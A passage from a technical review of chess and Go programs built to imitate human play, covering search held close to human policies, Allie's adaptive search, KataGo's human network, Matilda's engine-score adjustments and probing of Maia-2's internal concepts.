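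The example position suggests why accuracy peaks. With 49 visits and c = 2, the exact solution gives the recapture 39 percent and the sacrifice 32 percent, so the human favorite is still the top choice. At c = 1 the sacrifice leads with 63 percent. A high constant changes the top choice only where the search finds a large difference in value, as when the network's favorite move loses a piece two moves later. A player with time to calculate will often notice such a loss too. A low constant also changes the top choice because of small differences that people don't see.

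The gains in accuracy from search are small. The standard error is about 0.1 points, so the improvement of 0.2 points for 1100-rated players is barely distinguishable from chance. The improvement of 1.1 points for 1900-rated players is well above the standard error, but Maia-3 later improved on the original networks by more than five points without search.

Strength alone does not bring these gains. Jacob and colleagues also tested KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, using three networks that ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level. The networks matched 35 to 43 percent of the professionals' moves, at least 14 percentage points below the imitation network.

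### The moves below the top choice

To see whether search also improved the rest of the distribution, Jacob and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the average penalty that imitation training reduces. Raw visit shares don't work here because they give unvisited moves probability zero, which makes the penalty infinite if the person played one. Jacob and colleagues instead used the exact solution from Grill and colleagues, with the search's final values. They also left |A| out of the formula for λ, making λ equal to c/7, because Go can have 362 legal moves and one imaginary visit for each would far outnumber the 49 real ones.

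In chess, search at c = 2 lowered the cross-entropy for 1900-rated players from 1.440 to 1.418 nats (perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13). In Go, the lowest cross-entropy with search was 1.359, down from 1.388. At c = 1, search did no better than the network alone, with 1.443 in chess and 1.391 in Go. So the claim that search at this setting can win over 90 percent of games while predicting people better holds only for the program's top choice of move, not for its whole distribution over moves.

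### Why search helps most with strong players

Search adds 0.2 points of accuracy for 1100-rated players, 0.5 for 1500 and 1.1 for 1900. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so search helps more when imitating them. Stronger players should also respond to smaller differences in value, which would explain why the best constant is 5 for the two weaker groups and 2 for the strongest.

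The effect of the clock supports the planning explanation. With the same Maia 1900 network and players in the same rating band, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 with ten minutes, and 2.2 with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. For 1500-rated players, the gain rose from 0.2 points in the shortest games to 0.7 in the longest. Some of these figures are noisy because few people play the slower games, but the trend appears in both groups. Another possible explanation is that Maia 1100's search may be working with worse value estimates, because the network learned them from the erratic results of games between 1100-rated players. But poor estimates would not produce this trend, since the network is the same whatever the time limit.

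The gain from search is also larger when a network predicts players rated above the ones it learned from. Adding search to the Maia 1500 network improves its predictions more for 1900-rated players than for 1500-rated ones. As players get better, they seem to learn something similar to what a search held close to human play adds to a model of weaker players.

All of this supports the earlier explanation that imitation policies play worse than the people they copy because the people calculate and the policies do not. As Maia-3 showed, a larger network also helps most with strong players, so it may learn some of the same calculation and leave less for search to add.

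### The dispute over whether search harms prediction

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues added 10 simulations to Maia and lost 5 to 10 points of accuracy. Using more simulations made no difference. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the Maia group's use of a standard engine's search parameters. This is plausible because engine developers tune their parameters to win games. A setting that quickly overrides the network's first guess is useful when that guess is only a starting point, but harmful when it is a prediction of what a person will do.

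I doubt that the constant is the whole explanation. Even at c = 0.5, the lowest value Jacob and colleagues tried, their search lost only 0.8 points for 1900-rated players and 3.7 for 1100-rated ones. The formula for λ also implies that a search with 10 simulations should stay closer to the network than one with 50, and that adding simulations should have made the predictions worse, but they did not change. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues do not state their constant, so nobody can check the explanation from the two papers alone.

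Another difference may be how a search values moves it has not tried. The selection formula needs a Q for every move, but with few simulations most moves have no visits. Jacob and colleagues give such a move the plain average value of the moves already tried in that position. Other programs count it as a loss or use the position's running average, sometimes with a deduction. The choice can change the search's behavior even in long runs, and published work often omits it.

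The value given to untried moves might also help explain why the champion models in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* lost 19 points with 100 simulations and c at 1.5. With |A| left out, those settings give a λ of 0.15, close to the 0.14 at which search improved predictions for 1900-rated players. The paper attributes the loss to broader exploration, but the constant can't account for so large a drop, and champions should have benefited from search more than club players. If the program counted untried moves as draws, search from a bad position would tend to try all of them before returning to a tried move, which would scatter the visits. This is a guess, and poor values from Maia-2 could have a similar effect.

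The Maia group has since accepted that search can help. Tang and colleagues write in the Maia-2 paper that a search of this kind can improve prediction accuracy, and *Chessformer* credits the 2022 work with slightly better move matching. Jacob and colleagues also cite earlier promising results in Go from 2017 and in the card game Spades from 2018. A search set up to find the best move usually harms prediction, but search does not inherently do so.

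### Strength against a network and strength against people

All the win rates come from games against the network without search, in which the network sampled its moves from its probabilities and the searching program sampled from its visit shares. This could favor the searching program for a reason unrelated to planning, because the network occasionally samples an absurd move, which 50 simulations would usually leave with no visits.

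Jacob and colleagues therefore repeated the games at a temperature of 0.3, which makes both sides favor their more likely moves. At c = 10, the win rate in chess fell from 72 to 62 percent, so the bare network's stray moves probably accounted for part of the advantage there. At c = 1, it stayed at about 93 percent, so stray moves can't explain much of the advantage there.

A 92 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 430 rating points. Maia 1900 plays hundreds of points below the people it imitates, so search looks like a way to close the gap, and Jacob and colleagues call their results clear evidence that a well-tuned program could match those players better. But they did not test the program against people. The search also had an unusual advantage in these games because it simulated its opponent's replies using the opponent's own move probabilities. The same network predicts a human's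 move only about half the time, so the lead over human players may well be smaller.

The experiment also does not show which constant would produce a 1900-level player. Predictions are best at c = 2, where search plays about 350 points above the network alone, but the network may not be exactly that far below the 1900 level.

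## Allie: search time matched to human thinking time

Jacob and colleagues made imitation policies much stronger by adding a little search, but they tested them only against other programs. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) tested this combination against people. Their chess program, Allie, imitates human moves at a requested rating and predicts how long a person would think about each move. Its search simulates more continuations when the predicted thinking time is longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie performed on average within 49 rating points of its opponents' level.

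### A chess game as a list of moves

Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters and the same design as the language model GPT-2. Its training started from GPT-2's weights. Its tokens are 1,968 chess moves, each written as a starting square and a destination. The network receives only the list of moves so far, so it has to infer where the pieces stand. It does this almost perfectly. Its most probable move was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9 percent of positions from games of random moves. The lowest rate was 96.6 percent, in positions from random games where the king was in check.

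The list begins with both players' ratings and the time control, which is the thinking time each player gets for the game. If every rating had its own token, each token would appear in few games, and the network would have no information that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced the blend of a weak and a strong token that Maia-3 later adopted. Allie's two tokens stand for ratings of 500 and 3000, so for a rating k the weak token's share is (3000 − k) / 2500, or 60 percent at 1500.

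The training data were 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, sampled so that all rating levels appear about equally often. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, the number of seconds a person would take, and the expected result. Training minimizes the sum of the usual penalty for giving the human move a low probability and the squared errors of the predicted time and result. No chess engine supplies evaluations at any stage.

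### Thinking time, resignation and who will win

Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with human players' actual times. The predictions are too short when players think for a long time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hedging, since people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. Any model trained on squared error would do the same, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average time for similar positions.

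Allie's vocabulary includes a token for resignation. Allie resigns when that token is more probable than any legal move and the expected result is below −0.9, close to a certain loss. It resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1 percent of the others. That detection rate may depend heavily on the test. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two models with a resignation output, and neither detected more than half of the resignations in the paper's test set.

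Allie's value function estimates who will win when people play on from a position, which can differ from the result under perfect play. In one opening position, Stockfish gave Black a 77 percent chance of winning, while Allie gave White 79 percent. Black needed a series of precise moves, made a mistake, and lost within five moves. Over many games between players rated within 10 points of each other, Allie's values predicted the eventual winner from middlegame positions 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for Stockfish's. But Allie's values are unreliable when the result depends on a sacrifice or a forced checkmate. In another position, Allie gave Black a 67 percent chance of winning although White could win by sacrificing the queen, and the human player found the move.

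### How the adaptive search works

Allie has two versions with search. The simpler one runs 50 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search on every move, using Allie's move probabilities and values. The adaptive version predicts how long a human would think about the position, then multiplies that time by a constant and rounds down to get the number of simulations. Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that positions get 50 simulations on average.

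Suppose the average predicted thinking time is 4 seconds. Each predicted second then adds 12.5 simulations, so a recapture predicted to take people 0.8 seconds gets 10 simulations, and a position predicted to take them 12 seconds gets 150.

The penalty for departing from the anchor policy normally shrinks as simulations accumulate, so a longer search would also move further from human play. Zhang and colleagues cancel this effect by scaling the exploration constant with the square root of the number of simulations, which makes it 1.7 times as large at 150 simulations as at 50. The extra simulations therefore improve the estimates of the moves' values without weakening the penalty.

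A blitz player makes many moves almost instantly, by recognition, and saves time for the few positions where the first idea may be wrong. An imitation policy without search plays a move much like that first idea. Fifty simulations are mostly wasted on a forced recapture but may be too few when a natural-looking move loses a piece. The adaptive version therefore runs more simulations in positions where people stop to check.

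Some evidence from human games supports using time as a guide to difficulty. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that players rated 2000 or more in Lichess blitz games thought longest when an engine rated the best move only about a tenth of a pawn ahead. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) explains its chess data by assuming that experts quickly sense which positions need longer thought.

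The blitz result also points to a weakness of the method. If two moves differ by a tenth of a pawn, choosing the worse one does little harm, and 150 simulations can't gain much there. Adaptive search helps only if people also slow down when a mistake would do serious damage.

### Games against 2,412 people

Zhang and colleagues ran their programs on Lichess for several weeks and collected 7,483 blitz games with 2,412 players. In their invitation, *Play against @AllieTheChessBot, yet another human-like chess bot*, they asked each volunteer to play three games, because the configuration changed after every game. The games were casual and unrated, and the players knew they were facing a bot.

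The five configurations were the original Maia and four versions of Allie. Maia used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. The first version of Allie had no search, was set to the opponent's rating, and chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities. The second also had no search, but was always set to 2500 and always played its most probable move. The other two added search to the first version, one fixed and one adaptive.

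To measure calibration, Zhang and colleagues grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and converted each configuration's score in a band into a performance rating. A score of 50 percent gives a performance rating equal to the opponents' average rating. The skill gap is the absolute difference between the performance rating and that average.

| Configuration | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
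|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, top move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was a fair match for players rated below about 2100 but too weak for higher-rated players. Against players above 2400, it scored 11.1 percent and Maia scored 12.5 percent. Adaptive search removed that shortfall. With adaptive search, Allie's largest error was against 1100-rated players. It was 95 points too strong for them and so would score about 63 percent, whereas without search it was only 34 points too strong. Drawing moves at random seems to restore the individual blunders that a model loses when it always plays its first choice, but search then removes some of them.

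Always playing the policy's top move improves Allie much less than search does. Against 2500-rated players, both versions without search were set to about the same rating, so the 124-point gap between them is roughly what Allie loses by sampling moves from the policy instead of always playing the top one. Adaptive search gained 392 points over plain Allie, so most of the shortfall came from the policy's preferred moves rather than from random selection, as one would expect if the policy lacks calculation.

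The advantage of adaptive over fixed search is less certain. If the games were spread evenly over the five configurations and eight rating bands, each combination would have about 190 games, giving each performance rating a standard error of about 25 points. Even a perfectly calibrated program would then show an average gap of about 20 points by chance. The improvement from 127 to 49 is therefore solid, while the one from 80 to 49 is suggestive.

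Nearly all of the benefit of adapting appears against the strongest opponents, where the two versions were 210 points apart. Games at that level were probably scarce, since only 0.4 percent of Lichess players are rated above 2500. (One win in nine games and one in eight would give the scores of 11.1 and 12.5 percent, though larger samples can produce them too.) The average of 50 simulations also covers all positions, so if Allie predicts longer thinking times in strong players' games, the adaptive version searched more than the other version in those games.

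### Why accuracy barely moved

Search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, with a margin of error of 0.1 on each figure. The fixed and adaptive versions were equally accurate, but their results against the strongest players differed by 210 points, so accuracy alone gives little indication of the search's value.

The two measures weigh moves differently, because accuracy counts every move equally while a single move can decide a game. Suppose a policy loses a piece once every 40 moves and search prevents it. Accuracy rises by only 2.5 points even if the human would have played the safe move every time, but the program stops losing a piece in almost every game. Average accuracy also covers players of all levels, and adaptive search matched human moves better than plain Allie only at ratings of about 2300 and above. Accuracy also misses the unlikely blunders that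 a program makes when it draws its moves at random.

For the same reason, Maia-3's higher accuracy without search does not tell us whether it could hold its own against a 2500-rated player.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit on Allie's accuracy, because doubling its parameters raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while halving the training data lowered it by a full point. Maia-3 casts doubt on this conclusion, since it was more accurate with less than a quarter of the parameters. *Chessformer* argues that a list of moves represents chess poorly because each token has to stand for the whole board. Allie's design may therefore have limited its accuracy as much as the data did.

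### What the players noticed

In the survey after each game, 28.9 percent of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, against 24.8 percent for Maia. The difference in enjoyment was larger, at 38.6 to 27.5 percent. One player praised Allie for resigning exactly when a person would, while another never got it to resign. A player rated 2038, who faced the version without search, lost trust in it when it gave away a piece in a gift that "seemed to come out of nowhere." Another, rated 2004, found adaptive Allie too willing to trade pieces when it was already a piece down, and thought a person would avoid trades and hope for the opponent to make a mistake later.

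People repeatedly complained that Allie blundered late in the game and took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues point out that Allie predicts moves more accurately toward the end of a game. That doesn't refute the complaint about blunders, because many endgame moves are easy to predict, and a program can match nearly all of them and still lose the game by getting one important move wrong.

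Dziwniel and Lu attribute the long waits to Allie predicting a single time for each position, averaged over the moves a person might choose. But when only one move is reasonable, nearly everyone chooses it, so averaging over moves has little effect. Differences in how long players take over the same move seem a likelier cause. If nine people recapture after one second and a tenth takes 15, the average is 2.4 seconds, which is too slow for almost all of them. Dziwniel and Lu's own model predicts a distribution of times for each move, so a bot could draw a typical time from it.

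Allie's network also doesn't take the time left on the clock as an input. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models, one with clock information and one without. When players had less than 5 percent of their time left, they moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The model with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. People blundered on 11.6 percent of these moves, and the model with clock information on 11.4 percent. The model without it blundered on 9.5 percent, so it played too well to match people who are short of time.

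Adaptive search could make this worse, because overestimating the thinking time also makes Allie run too many simulations. Allie does receive the time control, so its errors may be smaller than the second model's. Its accuracy figures don't measure this problem, because the test excludes moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

In Dziwniel and Lu's comparison, clock information improved move prediction by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points in the most hurried positions. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a gain of 2.4 points from the clock and time control together in the slower rapid games.

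### Holding its own at 2500

Zhang and colleagues overstate adaptive Allie's skill when they describe it as having the strength of a grandmaster against grandmaster-level opponents. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and Lichess uses a different scale. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a forum post about another chess model, includes a guess that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same skill. By that estimate, Allie's strongest opponents were at about 2200 to 2300 on the FIDE scale.

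The casual setting may also have inflated the bots' performance ratings. Maia's strongest network imitates 1900-rated players and usually plays below their level, yet it earned a performance rating of 2138 against the top band, the same as Allie earned when set to about 2500. Perhaps setting a network to a higher rating achieves little without search. But strong players who don't take games against bots seriously will also drop some points to any opponent, which raises every rating in that column.

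Allie without search fell far short of the strong players it imitated, and an average of 50 simulations made up the difference using only what the network had learned from human games. Even with a few hundred points taken off, this result suggests that human games contain enough information about plausible moves and likely winners to support expert play, once a program combines the two by looking ahead. Adaptive Allie reached but did not surpass the level of people already in its training data. Zhang and colleagues kept the average at 50 simulations, so their games do not show how much stronger Allie would play with a longer search that used the same human-trained values, which have a blind spot for sacrifices.

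## KataGo's human-play network and Matilda: superhuman evaluation behind a human model

Allie's search relied on values learned from human games. A designer can instead take the values from a superhuman engine and use the human model only to propose moves. The Go program KataGo has offered this combination since 2024. Matilda, a newer chess system, learns during training how far the engine's scores should change the human model's predictions.

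An engine's values are based on much better play than people manage. A program that only has to win should use them, but they are less obviously suitable for predicting a person's moves, because people act on their own judgment of a position. Suppose an engine rates a piece sacrifice highly because of a line that needs eleven precise moves. A search with a fixed penalty raises the probability of that sacrifice as much as it would for an equally valuable one that pays off two moves later, although people find the second far more often.

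### KataGo's human network

KataGo's ordinary networks learn by self-play and are poor at predicting professional moves. In July 2024 the project added a separate network trained on a large number of human games. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, was also one of three equal first authors on Jacob and colleagues' paper about keeping search close to human play.

The user chooses what kind of player the network imitates. Amateur Go ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. The project's release notes, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show how the predictions differ by rank. At 20 kyu, a beginner's rank, the network predicts that Black will just follow White and attach a stone. At 1 dan it favors moves that make good local shape, and at 9 dan it predicts a move at a precise weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves. For professionals,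 the user can choose a year instead of a rank, going back to 1800 according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*. The network can also predict play in handicap games, as KataGo's *Extra Networks* explains.

The human network normally runs alongside a self-play network, and a settings file determines what each contributes. One example file makes KataGo imitate 5-kyu players. Other settings steer its analysis toward variations people would play, or make it play strongly in a human style. A later release, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, added an example for noticeably human-biased play, which the project tentatively rates as "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman)".

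In the selection formula for tree search, the human network can supply the move probabilities τ(a) while the self-play network supplies the values behind Q(a). This combination also required a change in how KataGo reports its searches. Normally, the number of simulations that examine a move is almost the same as the number the selection formula would assign to it, so one count shows both how carefully KataGo checked the move and how strongly it favors that move. Under some human-play settings the two numbers differ greatly, so KataGo now reports them separately. Someone reviewing a game can then have KataGo search a tempting move deeply without mistaking the high simulation count for a recommendation.

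Used without search, the human network has the same weakness as the chess models. KataGo's documentation compares its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (calculation) and says they are less accurate at high dan ranks. Choosing moves from its probabilities also raises the problem that Maia and Allie faced. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda compared always playing the most probable move with drawing moves at random from the network's probabilities. A compromise that favors the likelier moves came closer to the desired strength than either method. They also made the network's play more human by correcting its probabilities for each move's distance from the previous one, so the network had not fully captured where people tend to play next.

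One possible use of KataGo in teaching needs both networks. A student may make two mistakes that the engine rates as equally bad. If the human network predicts that even somewhat stronger players would make the first, but that most players of the student's own rank would avoid the second, the second is more worth reviewing.

### Learning how much an engine's score should count

A λ set by hand applies the same trade-off between value and human likeness to every position. *Matilda*, a 2026 preprint by Jason Carlson, describes a system that learns the adjustment from human games instead.

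Matilda starts from the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and leaves it unchanged during training. Maia-3 lists its 16 most probable moves. The list contains the move the person played in 99.9 percent of positions from players rated 2500 to 2800 and in 99.7 percent above 3000. Stockfish then searches those 16 moves to a depth of 14 and gives each one a score.

A small network with 1.7 million parameters compares the candidates. For each move it receives Maia-3's assessment, Stockfish's score, the loss relative to the best candidate, and the move's rank in both lists. It also receives Maia-3's internal representation of the position, the time control and, optionally, 32 numbers that describe the player's style. It outputs an adjustment δ(a) for each candidate, and the final probabilities are

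p(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp( δ(a) ),

where τ(a) is Maia-3's probability and δ(a) is zero for moves outside the 16. All the adjustments start at zero, so the untrained system predicts exactly what Maia-3 does. Training then changes them to raise the probability of the moves people actually played.

This has the same form as the one-line solution for regularized search, with δ(a) in place of v(a)/λ. In the earlier example with λ at 0.1, regularized search always multiplied the odds of a sacrifice relative to a recapture by 7.4 when the sacrifice was worth 0.20 more. Matilda can multiply those odds by 12 in a position where strong players usually find the sacrifice and leave them unchanged where players usually miss it. It can also make the engine's top move less likely. But the small network receives only Stockfish's scores and ranks, not the variations behind them, so it has to infer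 from other information how hard a move is to find.

Learning the weight also means that the designer cannot lower λ to get a stronger player than any in the human data. Matilda's training instead finds whatever adjustment best predicts those players, so Carlson's results measure prediction and not how well Matilda would do in games.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do, which suggests that much of their advantage lies in recognizing promising moves. Matilda uses Maia-3 as a model of recognition and Stockfish as a substitute for calculation, so that one can measure what Stockfish adds to Maia-3.

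### Larger gains for stronger players

Carlson tested Matilda on 1.56 million decisions from rated blitz and rapid games on Lichess, played later than the games in the training data. The table gives the reduction in average imitation-training loss. Matilda's accuracy column includes the style information, but the loss column does not.

| Lichess rating | Decisions | Reduction in penalty | Maia-3 accuracy | Matilda accuracy |
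|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 12.0% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Above 3000 | 36,650 | 21.9% | 61.1% | 68.4% |

A reduction of 22 percent is large. If Maia-3's average penalty were 1.3 nats, it would lower the perplexity from 3.7 to 2.8.

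Maia-3 learned only from blitz games, so some of the gain in the mixed set comes from adapting to rapid games. On blitz games alone, Matilda cuts the penalty above 3000 by 18.5 percent and raises accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Style information adds only another 0.2 points.

The jump at 2800 comes partly from how Carlson prepared the data. He ran Stockfish on all positions from players above 2800, but for players between 2500 and 2800 he ran it only on positions from rapid games, which make up about 6 percent of the games at 2500 and above. Matilda therefore had no engine scores for most decisions in the first three rows. The small gains in those rows don't show that engine scores are useless for players at 2700, and we can't tell from the table at what rating the scores start to help.

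Another reason for the rise is that Maia-3 was trained on few games by players above 2600. In one middlegame position, changing the ratings given to Maia-3 lowered the probability of its top move from 0.65 to 0.27 at 3200, a change that has little support in its training data. Matilda might improve on such predictions simply by training on more games between top players.

To separate the two effects, Carlson trained paired versions on the same data with the same random seed, one with engine scores and one without. Stockfish's scores reduced the penalty by 2.3 percent at 2800 to 2900, 5.1 percent at 2900 to 3000 and 9.6 percent above 3000. Leela Chess Zero's scores reduced it by 2.5, 5.1 and 6.6 percent in the same ranges, so the benefit does not depend on one engine's way of searching. Carlson concludes that search, rather than additional data, produces Matilda's gains. The paired results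 show that the scores help, but the reductions are much smaller than the gains in the table. The paired versions were an early test on fewer games, so the difference between the two sets of figures does not isolate the effect of the extra data.

Each reported model comes from a single training run, so the margins of error reflect which players happened to be in the test set but not how much the results would vary if Carlson trained the models again.

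### Engines among the strongest "human" players

Carlson's audit found that, before filtering, accounts that Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its terms of service supplied 12 to 42 percent of the decisions in his sets for ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59 to 77 percent for 2900 to 3000, and 76 to 98 percent above 3000. A model trained on the unfiltered games would mostly learn to imitate engines at that level. These accounts supplied almost none of the decisions from 1000 to 2500.

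He excluded 2,892 such accounts from both training and testing and calls the remaining players verified humans, which is too strong because the check misses secret engine users whom Lichess has not yet caught. Undetected engine use would inflate the result that Matilda reports, since Stockfish's scores predict the moves of someone consulting Stockfish very well.

Part of Carlson's answer is that engine scores help most in positions where Maia-3's first choice is a tactical mistake that the player avoided. They reduce the penalty there by 41 percent, which he takes as a sign of human calculation rather than memorized engine moves. This is reasonable evidence against memorization, and the gains also survive when he removes positions that recur between a player's training and test games. But a player using an engine during the game would avoid the same mistakes, so this result can't be used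 to tell a cheat from a grandmaster.

He also points out that predictions improved for 91 percent of the 105 players above 3000, so a handful of busy accounts did not produce the whole effect. The gain is widespread, but it could still be larger for some players than for others. If predictions improved by 60 percent for engine users' moves and 6 percent for everyone else's, and Maia-3 predicted both groups about equally well, engine users would have to supply roughly 30 percent of the decisions to bring the average to 22. That would be a lot of undetected cheating, but it is not absurd in a group from which the filter has already removed most of the raw data.

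Matilda's gain was 23 percent on Carlson's additional set of games above 3000, from January 2023 to May 2025. Lichess had had at least a year to flag cheats in those games, which makes it less likely that the gain in recent games came from cheats Lichess had not yet had time to catch.

Accounts belonging to known grandmasters provide a more direct check, and Matilda's improvement on those rated above 2900 is far below the average for their rating bands. Matilda reduced the penalty by 6.2 percent for Magnus Carlsen, whose account was rated 3121, compared with 21.9 percent for all players above 3000. An intermediate version predicted Carlsen 5.4 percent worse than Maia-3 did, even though it improved on Maia-3 by about 20 percent for the whole group. For Alireza Firouzja and Daniil Dubov, both rated just above 2900, the reductions were 5.5 and 4.4 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for their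 band. For two grandmasters rated between 2800 and 2900, the reductions were 3.7 and 4.8 percent, close to the band's 4.3 percent.

The gain for these five players therefore stays between about 4 and 6 percent, while the average for all players rises steeply with rating. We would expect this if hidden engine use became more common toward the top. But the sample is only five players, with just 373 decisions from Carlsen, and Carlson presents the accounts as case studies rather than population estimates. In the 2900 to 3000 band, the typical player gained 7.0 percent, which is below the average because people who played more games gained more. Firouzja and Dubov are not far below that typical gain. Heavy play is consistent with engine use, but it also gives Matilda more of a player's earlier games to learn from.

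### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a cleaner test, because games from 2014 and 2015 were played before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, when no professional could have copied a superhuman engine. Carlson rebuilt Matilda for Go, using KataGo's human network to propose moves and an older self-play KataGo network to score them. He again trained paired versions with and without the scores.

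| Players | Accuracy of the human network | Reduction in penalty from engine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan, 2005–15 | 52.3% | −0.1% |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above, 2005–15 | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 52.1% | 1.8% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 55.5% | 2.2% |

The scores helped predict professional play in both periods, and the difference between the periods is within the margin of error. So an engine can improve predictions of expert play even when the experts never had an engine to learn from. This is Carlson's best answer to the suspicion about undetected engines.

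The contrast with amateurs is weaker evidence that only professionals calculate well enough for the scores to help, because KataGo searched the two groups' positions differently. For professionals, it searched each of 16 candidates separately with 150 simulations. For amateurs, it ran one search of 100 simulations on the whole position, which left about two thirds of the candidates without a score. Carlson notes the mismatch and does not treat the amateur result as proof that the effect is absent.

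In Go, the gain comes from positions where the player chose the search's favorite move. Among the 2025 professionals, the scores reduced the penalty in those positions by 34 percent when the human network's first choice lost at least a point, and by 23 percent when that choice was sound. When players chose any other move, the scores made the predictions 2 to 3 percent worse. The system has learned to assign more probability to the search's favorite, which improves its predictions overall because professionals choose that move often enough.

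The Go results confirm that the effect exists, but not that it is as large as in chess above 3000. The gain of about 2 percent for Go professionals is close to the 2.3 percent that Stockfish's scores added for chess players rated 2800 to 2900, but above 3000 the chess gain is 9.6 percent. This difference may come from the training data rather than undetected engine use. KataGo's human network learned from professional games, while Maia-3 trained on few games by players above 2600, which left more for an engine to correct. Undetected engine use could still account for much of the gain above 3000. It is a much less likely explanation for the smaller gains at 2800 to 2900, which match those of the known grandmasters, and it can't explain the gain for Go professionals in 2014 and 2015.

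## What a chess model still knows when it plays like a beginner

When KataGo imitates a 5-kyu player, a superhuman network runs beside the human one, so the program can play better than its weak moves suggest. Maia-2 is a single network with no engine, and it plays better or worse depending on the ratings it receives as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what a low rating changes inside that network. The network might compute less about the position, or it might compute the same things and give them less weight when it picks a move.

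Researchers conclude that Maia-2 keeps its chess knowledge when it plays like a beginner but uses it differently. Their evidence is good for simple facts about the board, such as which pieces are under attack, but weaker for the judgment that separates strong players from beginners.

### A million positions that only the higher settings solve

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 at all 11 of its rating settings on Lichess positions that Stockfish had evaluated, giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 picks a wrong move at low settings, switches to Stockfish's best move at some higher setting, and never switches back. They then narrowed these to the 1,147,280 positions where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder, meaning that it cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The board and the network's weights are the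 same at every setting, so only the rating can explain the change of move.

Tang and colleagues found a single switch of this kind in about 22 percent of positions. The blunder rule removes half the candidates, so the set represents perhaps one in nine ordinary positions.

To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues wrote rules for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover features such as forks, pins, king safety and open files. A short program can compute each concept from the current board without looking ahead. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the model fails to use at least one of these concepts at the low settings but uses it at the higher settings.

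### Reading concepts out of the network

The tool for this is the linear probe, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, had used to find human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Maia-2 processes a position through two attention blocks, and Jiao and colleagues summarized its internal state after each block as a list of 1,024 numbers, z. A probe for a concept such as "my knight is pinned" estimates the probability that the concept is present as

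p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b))),

where w holds one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on positions with known answers and leaves Maia-2 alone. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept, block and rating setting, then tested it on new positions. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The probes' accuracy averaged 96.0 percent after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied across the 11 settings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one setting averaged about 95.5 percent accuracy at the others. Even the worst pairing, with probes trained at the highest setting and tested at the lowest, scored about 93 percent. Maia-2 therefore represents these concepts in nearly the same way whether it is set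 to play like a weak player or a strong one.

### Getting the better move back

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the better moves from the low-rating states. Maia-2's rating input affects only the attention blocks. The output layer, which turns the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move, is the same for every rating. They retrained this layer to choose the best move at all 11 rating settings and left the rest of the network unchanged. The layer holds 8.2 percent of the network's parameters.

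They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. For each concept, they used only positions where it was present, the best move acted on it, and the blunder at the lowest setting did not. For example, if the concept is an enemy piece with too few defenders, capturing that piece acts on it.

Their other method, steering, changes the network's internal state and keeps the original output layer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384. Jiao and colleagues ranked the features by how well each one indicated a given concept. They then multiplied up to 20 of the top features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into a Maia-2 internal state, and ran the rest of the network. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

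The table shows how often each version chose the best move in test positions.

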